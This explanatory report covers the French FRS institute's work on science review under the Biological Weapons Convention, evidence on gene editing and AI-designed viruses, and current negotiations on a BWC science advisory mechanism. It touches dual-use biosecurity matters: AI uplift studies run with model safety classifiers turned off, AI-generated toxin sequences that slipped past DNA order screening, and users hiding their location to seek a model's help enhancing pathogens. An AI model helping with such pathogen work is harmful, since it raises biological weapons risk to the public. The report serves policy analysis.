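# The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique on science and technology review under the Biological Weapons Convention

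## The treaty, the institute and its work on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, also abbreviated BTWC, or CIAB or CIABT in French) is the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. Biology has changed a great deal since then, so the countries bound by the treaty, its states parties, need a way to spot important advances and judge what they mean for the ban. Diplomats call this science and technology review. The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS), a French defence and security research institute, examined how states parties do this, mainly in a February 2013 seminar and a January 2014 report for the French defence ministry. The treaty had no permanent body for the task then and still has none, although a Working Group of states parties has been negotiating one since 2022.

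### What the treaty bans

The BWC came into force on 26 March 1975. According to the United Nations, it was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It now has 187 states parties, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *The Fight against Biological Weapons* (2026).

Its core is Article I. States parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins if the kind or amount cannot be justified by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it. A second clause covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile ends. Article I does not list forbidden germs. A laboratory may grow poliovirus to make a vaccine, for example, but not to spread disease. This rule, which bases the ban on purpose rather than on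 a particular organism or technique, is called the general purpose criterion. The treaty does not explicitly prohibit the use of biological weapons, but Mazeaud and Bertherat (2024) note in *Risques biologiques émergents et CIABT* that it is now commonly understood to ban their use as well.

The ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies without amendment even to organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972. In an interview with the French bulletin Observatoire de la non-prolifération (2011), the political scientist Alexander Kelle said that the criterion legally protects the treaty against unforeseen scientific developments, and that states parties had confirmed this reading at successive reviews.

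Even when the treaty covers a new technique, governments still have to detect its misuse. In 1972 anyone who wanted poliovirus had to get it from an infected person or from a laboratory that held a sample, so a government could do much to control access by watching those laboratories. Biologists have since learned to build the virus from scratch, an example that Kelle also used. The treaty treats the synthetic virus like the natural one, allowing it in vaccine research and banning it in weapons. But a government that watches only stored samples can now miss someone who makes the virus. It needs people who know that the synthesis is possible, how much skill and equipment it takes, and whether an order of genetic material makes sense for the work the buyer describes. They have to judge the buyer's purpose from technical evidence, which changes as the science does.

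Kelle thought that reviewing the science only every five years, as states parties did, was too slow. He also thought it very uncertain whether they could apply the general purpose criterion at home in a way that would prevent misuse, since the treaty has no compliance system. The second problem is harder, because a government with better information about new techniques still needs laws and staff to act on it.

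Article X commits states parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, while Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Much of the relevant technology is dual use, meaning that what helps to spread a disease deliberately often also helps to stop a natural outbreak. Richard Guthrie, a long-standing observer of BWC meetings who wrote in the same issue of the bulletin, described the two articles as halves of a bargain that governments weigh differently. States with a strong technological base tend to see the BWC mainly as a means of controlling dangerous materials and would rather discuss development elsewhere. Others see scientific development as the key to their future and use Article X to justify spending scarce government resources on the treaty. They ask for "full" implementation of the article, though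 Guthrie found it unclear what that would mean. Any discussion of new biology involves both articles, since a technique that worries one delegation may be one that another hopes to obtain.

Article XII provides for a review of how the treaty is working, which must take account of new scientific and technological developments. In practice, states parties hold a Review Conference about every five years, as the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022) explains. The tenth is due in 2027. Article XII does not specify who should gather the evidence and who should assess it between conferences.

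### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC has never had a verification system, and France stayed outside the treaty until 1984 because of this. Some governments have wanted such a system, but Guthrie wrote that others thought verification impossible and feared that weak checks would only create a false sense of security. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. From 2002 the states parties turned to a more modest programme of yearly meetings, in which experts discussed one or two set topics and diplomats took them up some months later. The programme was not to reopen the talks on verification. The French foreign ministry says that compliance still depends on the good faith of the states parties.

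The treaty's permanent staff is the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a United Nations team created by the Sixth Review Conference in 2006. It serves as the treaty's secretariat and had only three members in 2011. The ISU helps governments with administration and with their confidence-building measures, which are yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and research. It also keeps up contacts with scientific institutions. Three people with that workload could hardly also follow all of the life sciences. Patrice Binder, a retired military medical general then at the French medical research institute Inserm, praised the unit's work in the 2011 bulletin. He also reported that only about 70 of the 165 states parties sent in declarations, up from 51 in 2005.

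The Biological Weapons Convention is usually compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has its own organisation, the OPCW. In a 2013 special issue of the Observatoire de la non-prolifération, Elisande Nexon of the FRS wrote that OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared military and industrial sites, and that any state party may demand a short-notice inspection on another's territory, though none had yet done so. The OPCW also has a standing panel of experts, the Scientific Advisory Board. But the OPCW's director-general at the time, Ahmet Üzümcü, wrote in the same issue that the organisation had to find ways to improve the exchange between the board and its political bodies.

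### The institute and its clients

The FRS dates from 1998. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's profile of the institute, *Foundation for Strategic Research*, describes it as an independent research centre and the leading French think tank on defence and security. The FRS is also one of the six institutes that coordinate a European network of more than 100 research centres on non-proliferation, which the Council of the European Union set up in July 2010 (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2023). The institute joined the International Astronautical Federation in 2025, and the federation's membership page, *Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique*, lists 71 researchers, 26 of them permanent. Its listed partners include the French ministries for the armed forces and foreign affairs, the prime minister's office, European institutions, private firms and, for particular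 projects, foreign governments.

The French state has been the main client for the institute's work on biological weapons. An early example is a colloquium held in Paris in January 2000. The title page of its proceedings, the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *La prolifération biologique* (2000), names both the defence and foreign ministries. The defence ministry also commissioned the 2013 seminar and the 2014 report, and France shared the cost of a later exercise with Britain. The institute calls itself independent, but a government that pays for a study chooses the question. The institute's answers are not necessarily French policy.

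Nexon links nearly all of this work. She joined the FRS in 2005, and her listed specialities are chemical and biological proliferation, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and public health as a security issue. She has taught on a master's course in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear health risks organised by the Val-de-Grâce school of military medicine, and has lectured on arms control at Sciences Po in Paris. Her profile does not list her academic training.

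### From the 2011 bulletin to the emergency exercises

In November 2011, a month before the Seventh Review Conference, the Observatoire de la non-prolifération devoted its special issue to the BWC. CESIM, a Paris centre separate from the FRS, produced the bulletin with the participation of the defence ministry's Delegation for Strategic Affairs. The bulletin is easy to mistake for an FRS publication because Nexon wrote for it and Benjamin Hautecouverture, who edited it and interviewed Kelle, also appears on the FRS's list of researchers.

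Nexon's article dealt mostly with safety and security in laboratories. She proposed collecting the rules and good practices that states parties had adopted, either in a database or through the existing yearly declarations. Towards the end, she suggested that scientists could be more closely involved in assessing what scientific and technical advances meant for the treaty, and said that states parties would have to consider whether the ISU had the means for its role. This proposal takes up only a sentence or two and specifies no committee, membership or timetable.

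Others in the issue went further. Kelle wanted more frequent reviews, with a mandate for the ISU to support any working group that carried them out. He also wanted better coordination with the OPCW on toxins and bioregulators (natural compounds that control functions such as those of the nervous system), which lie between chemistry and biology and could be overlooked under both treaties. Raphaël Prenat and Isabelle Daoust-Maleval, of the Delegation for Strategic Affairs, listed a working group on questions such as scientific and technological change among the tools that France favoured. Their article carries a notice that it is not an official position of the ministry. None of these proposals was the FRS's own, but they show that people it worked with were already discussing the idea of a more regular review.

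Nexon published two other pieces on the treaty around the same time. One was an article in the journal *Sécurité Globale* ahead of the Review Conference, and the other was a 22-page paper on laboratory practice and biosecurity for the EU consortium, dated December 2011.

The defence ministry's contract for a larger study followed in October 2012. As part of that study, the FRS held a one-day seminar at Inserm in Paris on 20 February 2013 on what convergence, the merging of scientific fields, meant for the chemical and biological treaties. The question had come up at an FRS seminar on chemical weapons in 2008. The 2013 speakers came from institutions including universities, public laboratories, the World Health Organization and the FBI. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's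 *Technological convergence* (2013), the published account of the seminar, states that it is the rapporteur's personal interpretation and does not represent an FRS position.

The full study, *Les impacts de la convergence technologique sur les accords de désarmement* (Nexon and Binder, 2014), appeared on 31 January 2014 in French and English. It covers human enhancement and autonomous weapons as well as the chemical and biological treaties, and includes the seminar account as an annex. According to the notice at the front, by contrast, the views in this report are those of the FRS and not of the ministry. The report is therefore a much better source for the institute's own views.

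After 2014 the known FRS work on the BWC moved from reviewing science to studying how states would respond to an attack. Article VII provides for assistance to a state party exposed to danger by a violation of the treaty, but it does not explain how a government should ask for help or what should happen next. The FRS tested the article in two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. The first, held with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research in Geneva on 8 and 9 November 2016, had 26 participants from 14 states. Its scenario was an outbreak of pneumonic plague in a border region where two countries had recently been at war. The strain was genetically modified and had enhanced resistance to antibiotics.

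In *Article VII of the BTWC* (2017), the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's slides for a Geneva meeting, Nexon reported that the participants first treated the outbreak as a public health emergency and hesitated to invoke Article VII until someone had confirmed that the release was deliberate. Invoking it looked like accusing a neighbour, but waiting for proof would delay help. In *Triggering Article VII of the BTWC*, Zanders (2017) concluded that states might respond in entirely different ways depending on how each read the risks and the cause of the epidemic. Although the exercise was not about science review, it exposed a related gap, since the treaty has no organisation of its own that could settle the technical question of where an outbreak came from.

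The second exercise, held in Lomé on 28 and 29 May 2019 and co-organised with the ISU, brought together experts from nine French-speaking West African countries. According to The Trench's *Deciding on emergency assistance in case of biological weapons use*, the discussion centred on how help under the BWC would differ from the help any country can expect in a health emergency. The FRS published reports on the two exercises in July 2017 and August 2019. Between those dates, it and The Trench also published a history by Jean Pascal Zanders of how negotiators arrived at Article VII.

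No FRS publication on the BWC after August 2019 has been found, and none from any date on gene editing or AI-enabled biological design (the use of AI models to propose or alter biological molecules or genomes). Nexon was still at the institute in November 2020, when IRIS (2020), another French research institute, listed her for a webinar on defence and climate. The FRS's main documented work on science review dates from 2011 to 2014, and there is no basis for attributing any later view on the subject to the institute.

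## Whether gene editing and AI-enabled design change the FRS's 2014 assessment

In their 2014 report for the FRS, Nexon and Binder concluded that no major advance of the previous decade had called the scope of the biological and chemical weapons conventions into question. They saw no paradigm change yet, but warned that breakthroughs could still come in some fields. They thought such breakthroughs were hard to predict, partly because politics and economics influence whether anyone exploits a new technology. Since then, gene editing has become common and AI models have begun to propose whole viral genomes. Testing the 2014 judgement against these developments requires evidence from outside the FRS.

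### What the judgement rested on

Nexon and Binder looked closely at synthetic biology, which designs and builds new biological parts or systems, or alters natural ones. They noted that the field had no agreed definition. By the time they wrote, researchers had rebuilt poliovirus and the 1918 influenza virus, and in 2010 a team had announced the first bacterial cell controlled by a synthesised genome. Nexon and Binder treated these results as both promising and controversial. They quoted a warning from American academies that rapid DNA synthesis could help vaccine developers or people with malicious aims. They also mentioned French interest in a system for controlling exports of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA.

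The pages on computing are more optimistic and deal mostly with medicine. They describe software that predicts the shape of molecules, estimates a drug's toxicity early in development and helps doctors fit treatments to a patient's genes. In 2010, researchers could already choose from more than 1,400 online tools and databases. In their conclusions, Nexon and Binder listed computing among the technologies that were speeding up convergence, and noted a growing ability to design enzymes by computer. The software in this account helps specialists analyse data and model molecules, but it does not draft a genome for them.

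The FRS report came out in January 2014, when gene editing with CRISPR-Cas9 was new and before most of the security debate about it. CRISPR-Cas9 lets biologists alter a gene by cutting DNA at a chosen point. Binder (2025), in *La recherche scientifique face aux recherches duales à risque*, recalls that it caused what the journal *Science* called a craze in 2013.

The legal part of the 2014 judgement still holds, because the general purpose criterion also covers edited bacteria and AI-designed viruses. On a plain reading, though, a design model that serves ordinary research is not itself a weapon, and a government does not breach the Convention by hosting one. The government does have to find out what people are doing with the model. It is harder to say whether the new tools have changed the risk, and governments already disagreed about that over CRISPR.

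### Easier work or a new threat

James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, listed genome editing under weapons of mass destruction in his Worldwide Threat Assessment, which *Gene editing using CRISPR/Cas9* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2018) dates to 9 February 2016. He argued that research in countries with different regulatory or ethical standards from Western ones probably raised the risk of someone creating harmful agents, according to *France : un rapport officiel craint une utilisation malveillante des nouveaux OGM* (Noisette, 2017). He pointed to the technology's low cost, wide distribution and accelerating development. In May 2017 his successor, Dan Coats, moved genome editing to the section on emerging and disruptive technologies (Meunier, 2017). The move is weak evidence that US analysts thought the danger had fallen.

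The French National Consultative Council for Biosecurity (CNCB), which brings together scientists and senior officials, took a calmer view on 7 February 2017. It accepted that CRISPR made genomes easier and quicker to manipulate, but found that the tool did not then fundamentally increase the risk of biological weapons proliferation and was not a technological leap likely to create new threats. The government classified the full report and released only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the council's reasoning.

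The council worried more about synthetic biology, because better methods of building genomes might make it possible to recreate dangerous viruses without a natural sample. Binder, who sits on the council, confirmed this ranking in 2025 and added that such work had kept getting cheaper and faster. The two assessments are linked because Binder co-wrote the 2014 report, but the council's position is not the FRS's.

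Washington and Paris agreed that editing had become easier but disagreed about how much that mattered. Noisette inferred that if misuse is easier and cheaper, it may also happen more often. That depends on who the old methods were holding back. Christine Noiville, who chaired another French advisory body on biotechnology, told him that CRISPR was not so simple to use, and she too thought a malicious person or state would be more likely to choose synthetic biology.

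The same disagreement now extends to AI. Berche wrote in *The dangerous biology of pathogenic germs* (2024) that people could even use AI to conceive new germs that might serve as weapons. On 17 August 2026 Ambassador Frederico S. Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the BWC Working Group, opened its ninth session by citing recent reports of AI-designed viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that these capabilities might outpace states' collective ability to govern them and prevent their misuse (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). He also spoke of important opportunities for science and medicine. He was arguing for finishing the negotiations, not giving a technical assessment of the viruses.

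Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that matter, but that it cannot invent a virus from nothing or remove the need for biological supplies. He rejects both the prediction of a civilisation-ending supervirus and the claim that AI adds nothing to what the best human experts can do. If he is right, the French council's reasoning about CRISPR applies only in part to AI, because the dangers remain familiar but more people can create them.

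### How far a design is from a working agent

The viruses in the news in August 2026 were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. Researchers designed them with an AI model and then produced them in the laboratory. The team posted a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published the paper in early August 2026. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the viruses were more than 90 per cent similar to certain known bacteriophages and dangerous only to the bacterium *E. coli*. The model's training data did not include viruses that could infect plants or animals.

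The designs yielded real viruses, not just plausible sequences. Nexon and Binder's account of computing in 2014 contains nothing comparable. But the new viruses stay close to natural relatives, which fits Kaelber's view that AI modifies what already exists. The experiment also does not directly measure a model's ability to design a virus that infects people. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who studies biosecurity, told Pappas that scientists should be very cautious about extending the work to viruses of more complex organisms, and should not do so without safeguards. Responsible researchers therefore have good reason not to produce the most direct evidence of that ability.

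Protein design offers an indirect measure of progress. Kaelber writes that about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins meant to bind to a target worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025. A small team that once faced years of failed tests can now make progress at low cost, and he expects the resources needed for virus engineering to keep falling too. A virus is much more complicated than a single protein, so these figures can't be applied directly to viruses. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that experts do not have a good sense of how fast the capability is growing, or whether early signs of it would mean full capability within a year. They also do not know how much a model depends on data about a particular virus. A policy of withholding dangerous data protects less if a model can infer the missing part from other viruses.

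### How much practical skill still matters

A design still needs somebody who can carry it out. The best public evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants received training only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use the chatbots.

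Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that is not statistically significant. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), and its members got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, the AI users also became less convinced that the chatbots were helping them.

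Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may not have helped at all, or it may have more than doubled a beginner's chances. The result is evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025. But those models are now well over a year old and newer ones are considerably more capable, so it is weak evidence about what a beginner could do today.

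*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of AI help with written questions, coding and other digital work. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, while 47 with scientific or technical training and programming experience typically did one longer task each. Such a study can show whether AI helps a beginner plan or analyse data, but not whether that person could keep a cell culture alive, so the laboratory trial deserves more weight on this point.

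Neither study deals with government weapons programmes, which are the main concern of a treaty between states. Such a programme would employ trained virologists and would not depend on a chatbot to explain laboratory technique. Participants at a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 specialists similarly distinguished general chatbots, which may lower barriers for a wide range of users, from specialised design tools, which may raise the ceiling on what sophisticated actors can attempt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the account of the meeting, adds that variable experiments, poor data and the need for hands-on knowledge still constrain both groups. For the BWC, the greater concern is probably what sophisticated actors could do with design tools, but there is less public evidence about this.

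### Who would notice misuse

Much of the oversight of these tools is voluntary. The safety measures in the bacteriophage study were largely the researchers' own choice, and their model is open-source, so others have already adapted it for different tasks. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, also mostly by choice. According to Pappas, Microsoft found in 2025 that some AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could pass these checks, and developers quickly released software patches. Screening can therefore adapt, provided that someone is looking for its weaknesses.

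French officials saw part of this problem before the current AI models existed. According to Noisette, the CNCB noted in 2017 that states could rely only on self-regulation by the gene synthesis industry, whose main consortium covered 80 per cent of the companies. In 2025 Binder reported that the council had recommended negotiations on controlling transfers of gene sequences and monitoring access to the relevant databases, with the bodies that follow the BWC among those responsible. The council's working group had also found that scientists knew very little about the rules on dual-use transfers. Braun (2025), writing in *Revue des enjeux de sûreté, de sécurité et de dualité* from the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, explains that France follows high-risk dual-use research closely but has no specific regulation for it. A state party can therefore fully accept the ban and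 still have only a partial view of the work in its own laboratories.

Private companies may see more evidence of possible misuse than a treaty body does. Kaelber notes that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The BWC binds governments, which must implement it in national law, but it does not require companies to report such cases to a treaty body.

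Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI-made biological weapons as disconnected from reality. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants a layered system of defence in place before the capabilities are undeniably advanced. Lewis's objection applies less to science review than to new treaty limits on AI. The convention already bans biological weapons, and a review would only have to inform states parties of what the technology can do and where national controls are failing.

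### Whether a five-yearly review can keep pace

CRISPR drew wide attention in 2013, between the Review Conferences of 2011 and 2016. By the 2016 conference, US intelligence had already listed genome editing as a threat. The AI-designed bacteriophages appeared as a preprint in 2025, three years after the Ninth Review Conference and two before the tenth. In both cases, a new development became a security concern within a single review cycle. States parties also discussed science between Review Conferences, because in 2011 they had made it a standing item at their yearly meetings. Nexon and Binder considered this the main improvement in the process and wrote that somebody would have to evaluate how well it worked.

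More frequent meetings would help only if delegates had recent evidence to discuss. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. An annual report built on such studies would still describe models about three years old. Hong and colleagues published faster, about six months after their trial ended, but they needed a staffed laboratory and eight weeks of participants' time.

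Specialists at a Paris workshop in February 2025 favoured specific, measurable indicators with responses agreed in advance, according to *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025). Crossing a threshold would then trigger action even if nobody could calculate the full risk. To use this approach, the BWC would need experts to choose the indicators and check them between Review Conferences. In August 2026 states parties still disagreed about whether such experts should report every year or every five years. The chair warned that if the Tenth Review Conference only began a new process, some measures might have to wait for the eleventh, in 2032.

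## The proposed science advisory mechanism and where states disagree

In 2011, states parties made science a standing item on the agenda of their annual meetings, but they gave nobody the job of studying new developments between meetings. The Eighth Review Conference could have changed this in 2016. It failed to agree on a programme of work and left the task to the 2017 annual meeting, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The resulting programme, for 2018 to 2020, included a separate Meeting of Experts on science and technology. The United Nations (2019) describes this as a two-day meeting, open to every state party, with a chair from a different regional group each year. Participants could hear about new work in that time, but had little time to judge what it meant for the treaty.

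The Ninth Review Conference considered more ambitious proposals in 2022. Japan submitted a concept note and chart by the chair of the 2020 expert meeting, according to the list of conference papers kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In the final week, negotiators kept removing detail to find a text everybody could accept, according to CBW Events' *Opening of WG6 and setting the scene for discussion of S&T developments* (2025). They kept the aim of a mechanism to review and assess relevant science and advise states parties, but left its design to the Working Group.

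At first, some states wanted a small panel of selected members, and others wanted a body open to experts from every country. A small panel can examine a question closely but has no seat for most countries, while an open body can include them all but risks becoming another diplomatic meeting. Most delegations gradually accepted a combination, in which an open body leaves some of the work to smaller bodies. Agreeing on the details has taken longer. The Review Conference had urged the Working Group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but the December 2025 session closed without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025).

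### How the mechanism would work

The BWC *Draft final report of the Working Group*, dated 1 October 2025, sets out the mechanism's basic design. Negotiators have since revised the text several times, most recently in a version dated 27 August 2026, but have kept the design's three parts.

| Body | Members | Task | Regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each state party that nominates one | General review of the chosen topics | Four days a year |
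| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Report with findings and recommendations | Two meetings a year, three days each |
| Temporary working group | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | Detailed study of one question | As needed, for a limited time |

The mechanism would advise but have no authority over policy. Governments would nominate the experts for the two standing bodies, but the experts would serve in a personal capacity. The Review Conference would appoint the Reporting Committee from research institutes, universities, the biological industry and defence organisations. All members would have to be citizens of states parties.

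Assessed contributions, which are states parties' compulsory dues, would pay for the regular meetings and for Reporting Committee members to take part. Temporary working groups could also draw on voluntary contributions. CBW Events reported agreement on funding for committee members and temporary groups in February 2026. The October 2025 draft also provides for three new full-time posts in the Implementation Support Unit.

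The draft offers no similar help to experts in the Review Group, so their governments would presumably have to pay. The October 2025 text allowed them to take part online, but in August 2026 negotiators agreed that both standing bodies would meet in person in Geneva. Some poorer countries may therefore struggle to use their seats in the Review Group, which is meant to include every country. Under the 2025 text, a country without an expert at a meeting could send an observer instead and submit its expert's views in writing.

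### A hypothetical case

Suppose that in April 2029 a company releases an AI model that designs working viral genomes far more reliably than earlier models. The model would first have to be put on the agenda. The Review Conference would set broad themes. If it had chosen AI in biology as one of them in 2027, the 2025 rules would let any member of the Reporting Committee propose the new model as an agenda item. Otherwise, states parties would have to approve an additional topic. A broadly worded theme could save many months.

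Next, the Review Group would make a general review. Under the October 2025 timetable, it would meet within 90 days of the annual meeting of states parties, usually held in December. A model released in April would just have missed the group's meeting, so the group might not discuss it until early 2030. The Reporting Committee would then study the same topic at its two meetings that year. It might find that the model makes one stage of the work much easier but that a skilled laboratory is still needed, and recommend that governments test such models before release. If two members thought the danger was greater, the report would include their view.

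In the 2025 draft, the committee's report went straight to the annual meeting, together with the Review Group's own review. Under the compromise of August 2026, the committee's advice passes through the Review Group, which reports to states parties every year. Germany had pointed out that, under an earlier version of this idea, the Review Group might already have met by the time the committee finished. If the final calendar does not solve this, states parties could wait until 2031 for advice on a model released in 2029. They would probably wait about 20 months even without that delay.

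A temporary working group could be quicker. It might include people who build or test such models, and negotiators have agreed that its members could shorten the normal 60 days' notice for a meeting. But the 2025 draft requires a silence procedure to create the group, under which the proposal goes ahead unless a state party objects, so a single government could stop it. In February 2026 negotiators disagreed about who should have the power to create such groups, and in August they agreed that the groups "may be established for a specific time".

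The experts could not order the company to withdraw its model, whatever they found. Each government would decide whether to change its own rules, and the next Review Conference could adopt a common position.

### How much control governments should keep

Nearly all states parties accept the idea of the mechanism. When they discussed it in August 2025, those most concerned with security wanted it to help them understand new threats, and those most concerned with development stressed its benefits for international cooperation. According to CBW Events' *Scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2025), neither side criticised the other's priorities. The draft accommodates both, since the experts would advise on serious risks, useful discoveries and sharing information that helps countries build their own capacity. It is harder to settle how far governments should control the experts'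 work.

Russia submitted the only working paper on science at that session, which covered the mechanism's fundamental principles. It clarified its view of the experts' role in the debate on 18 August 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Russia argued that Article XII gives the Review Conference the task of considering scientific advances, and that nothing in the article had changed. It also held that a government is responsible for any expert it nominates. On this view, the experts assist a process that governments run, and the full conference remains central to it.

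Iran wanted a clear order in which the Reporting Committee would submit its work to the Review Group, which would then send its own advice to the Review Conference. Since every country may have an expert in the Review Group, this would prevent the 25-member committee from addressing governments directly without the involvement of the other countries. Iran also insisted on equitable geographical representation.

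The United States wanted the Reporting Committee to report to each annual meeting. It supported full disclosure of experts' backgrounds so that governments could weigh their advice, but opposed any wording on geographical or gender balance. France's priority was the experts' independence. It feared that the debates would otherwise become political and repeat the national positions already stated in the negotiations.

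Scientific organisations have taken part from outside the negotiations. In August 2026, a side event on lessons from other advisory bodies listed speakers from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board and the International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation of scientific academies and unions. According to UNODA, the organisers wanted to show the benefits of such bodies and inform the design of the BWC's own.

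### Choosing experts and trusting them

The draft would have experts declare any conflict of interest, such as shares in a company whose technology they assess. The chair, Ambassador Meyer, doubted that this would achieve much, since nobody had agreed what should happen if an expert lied. He asked whether states parties would blame the scientist or the government that nominated them. Russia feared that unfounded accusations could be used to block an expert's work, and preferred to let governments consider possible conflicts when choosing their nominees.

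Canada replied that scientists declare their interests all the time and that the purpose is not to punish anyone. The United States added that a person with no conflicts might have less useful experience. France proposed that experts declare their interests before their appointment, so that states parties could reconsider the appointment, and Peru wanted the duty to continue throughout the experts' term. India suggested making the declaration voluntary as a compromise, but Panama thought this could undermine the mechanism.

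Poland offered the best evidence on Russia's worry about abuse. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has a similar rule, which even invites members to report one another's possible conflicts of interest, and the Polish delegate had never seen a state party abuse it. This suggests that the rule can work, although one delegate's experience with another treaty cannot rule out abuse under the BWC. The debate ended without agreement.

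States also disagree about how to choose members. Niger asked for wording that would guarantee equitable geographical representation, because a promise to give it due consideration might change nothing. Many delegations agreed. Uganda later argued that a country with frequent outbreaks should be present when others discuss matters that affect it. The United States still refused the wording and gave no reason in the 18 August debate. The disagreement over gender was partly about phrasing, since Iran preferred "equal opportunities" for men and women to the more usual UN expression "gender balance".

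States parties have made more progress on procedure. On 21 August they agreed most of the text on the Reporting Committee's composition, and on how to replace members who leave early. But a difficulty with starting the mechanism emerged in February. Under a plan that was gaining support, the mechanism's chair would compile a list of proposed committee members for the Review Conference to approve. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) points out that the chair would have to be in office before the conference had created the mechanism. The first round would therefore need special arrangements.

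### Annual reports and the meaning of consensus

On 18 August Russia, Cuba and Iran opposed a separate yearly report from the committee to the annual meeting. Britain replied that saving up five reports for a Review Conference would seriously undermine their value. Panama and Singapore also wanted yearly information, and Niger suggested combining annual reports with a consolidated one before each Review Conference. The next day negotiators settled on an arrangement close to Niger's, in which the Review Group would report to states parties every year and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

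The compromise leaves largely open what governments may do with a report before the next Review Conference. Some states want the annual meeting to make decisions about the mechanism's work, while Russia and others want to reserve that power for the Review Conference. The chair set this dispute aside in August. There is a precedent for giving the annual meeting such a role, since the 2017 meeting adopted the work programme after the Review Conference failed to do so.

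He also set aside the question of consensus. Scientists often use the word to mean broad agreement, even with some dissent. In diplomacy it means that nobody objects, so a single state can block a decision. The October 2025 draft tries to combine the two by requiring experts to adopt reports by consensus while including minority views. This works if a dissenting expert is content to record a different opinion, but not if that expert refuses to let the report through at all.

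Negotiators have agreed that each Review Conference should decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate, but they have not agreed on whether the text should say "by consensus". Since BWC states have always made decisions by consensus in practice, one government could probably prevent renewal even if the words were left out.

### The link to the cooperation mechanism

States parties are negotiating the science mechanism alongside the cooperation mechanism, which would help countries obtain assistance and technology under Article X. CBW Events observed in 2025 that neither was likely to pass without the other. Negotiators have given them similar structures, each with a body open to all states parties and a smaller one to do much of the work.

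There are practical reasons for linking the science and cooperation mechanisms. Under the October 2025 draft, the smaller cooperation body would work with the science mechanism to identify discoveries that could lead to new joint projects. But because of the political link, disputes that have little to do with science review could hold up the science mechanism even if every country had accepted its design. In August 2026 the United States objected to the cooperation fund accepting money from outside the states parties, while the Netherlands wanted the European Union to be able to contribute. Countries also disagreed about restrictions on exports of biological equipment and knowledge.

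Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, heard individual delegates ask whether another forum might work better. He thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice. It has nothing like Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance two mechanisms, but they would also lose the provision that many developing countries value most.

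### How the design compares with the proposals of 2011

The FRS has published no known assessment of the draft, but the design takes up several ideas that were already in the 2011 bulletin. Nexon had suggested there that scientists could be more closely involved in assessing new developments. Kelle had wanted more frequent reviews, with support for any working group that carried them out, and better coordination with the OPCW.

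The draft goes furthest in involving scientists. The Reporting Committee would include people active in research and industry, and the Review Conference would have to consider the range of their expertise. But governments control the nominations, and the October 2025 text reserves no place for computer scientists. A committee made up mostly of microbiologists could struggle to judge an AI design tool. AI developers have already briefed delegates informally. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were on the programme of a side event in August 2026. Temporary working groups could give developers a formal role.

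Those groups would also make deeper study possible if governments allowed and funded them. Experts need some freedom to suggest questions because they may know of developments that diplomats have not thought to ask about. Guthrie made a similar point in February when he warned against making the reporting process too rigid.

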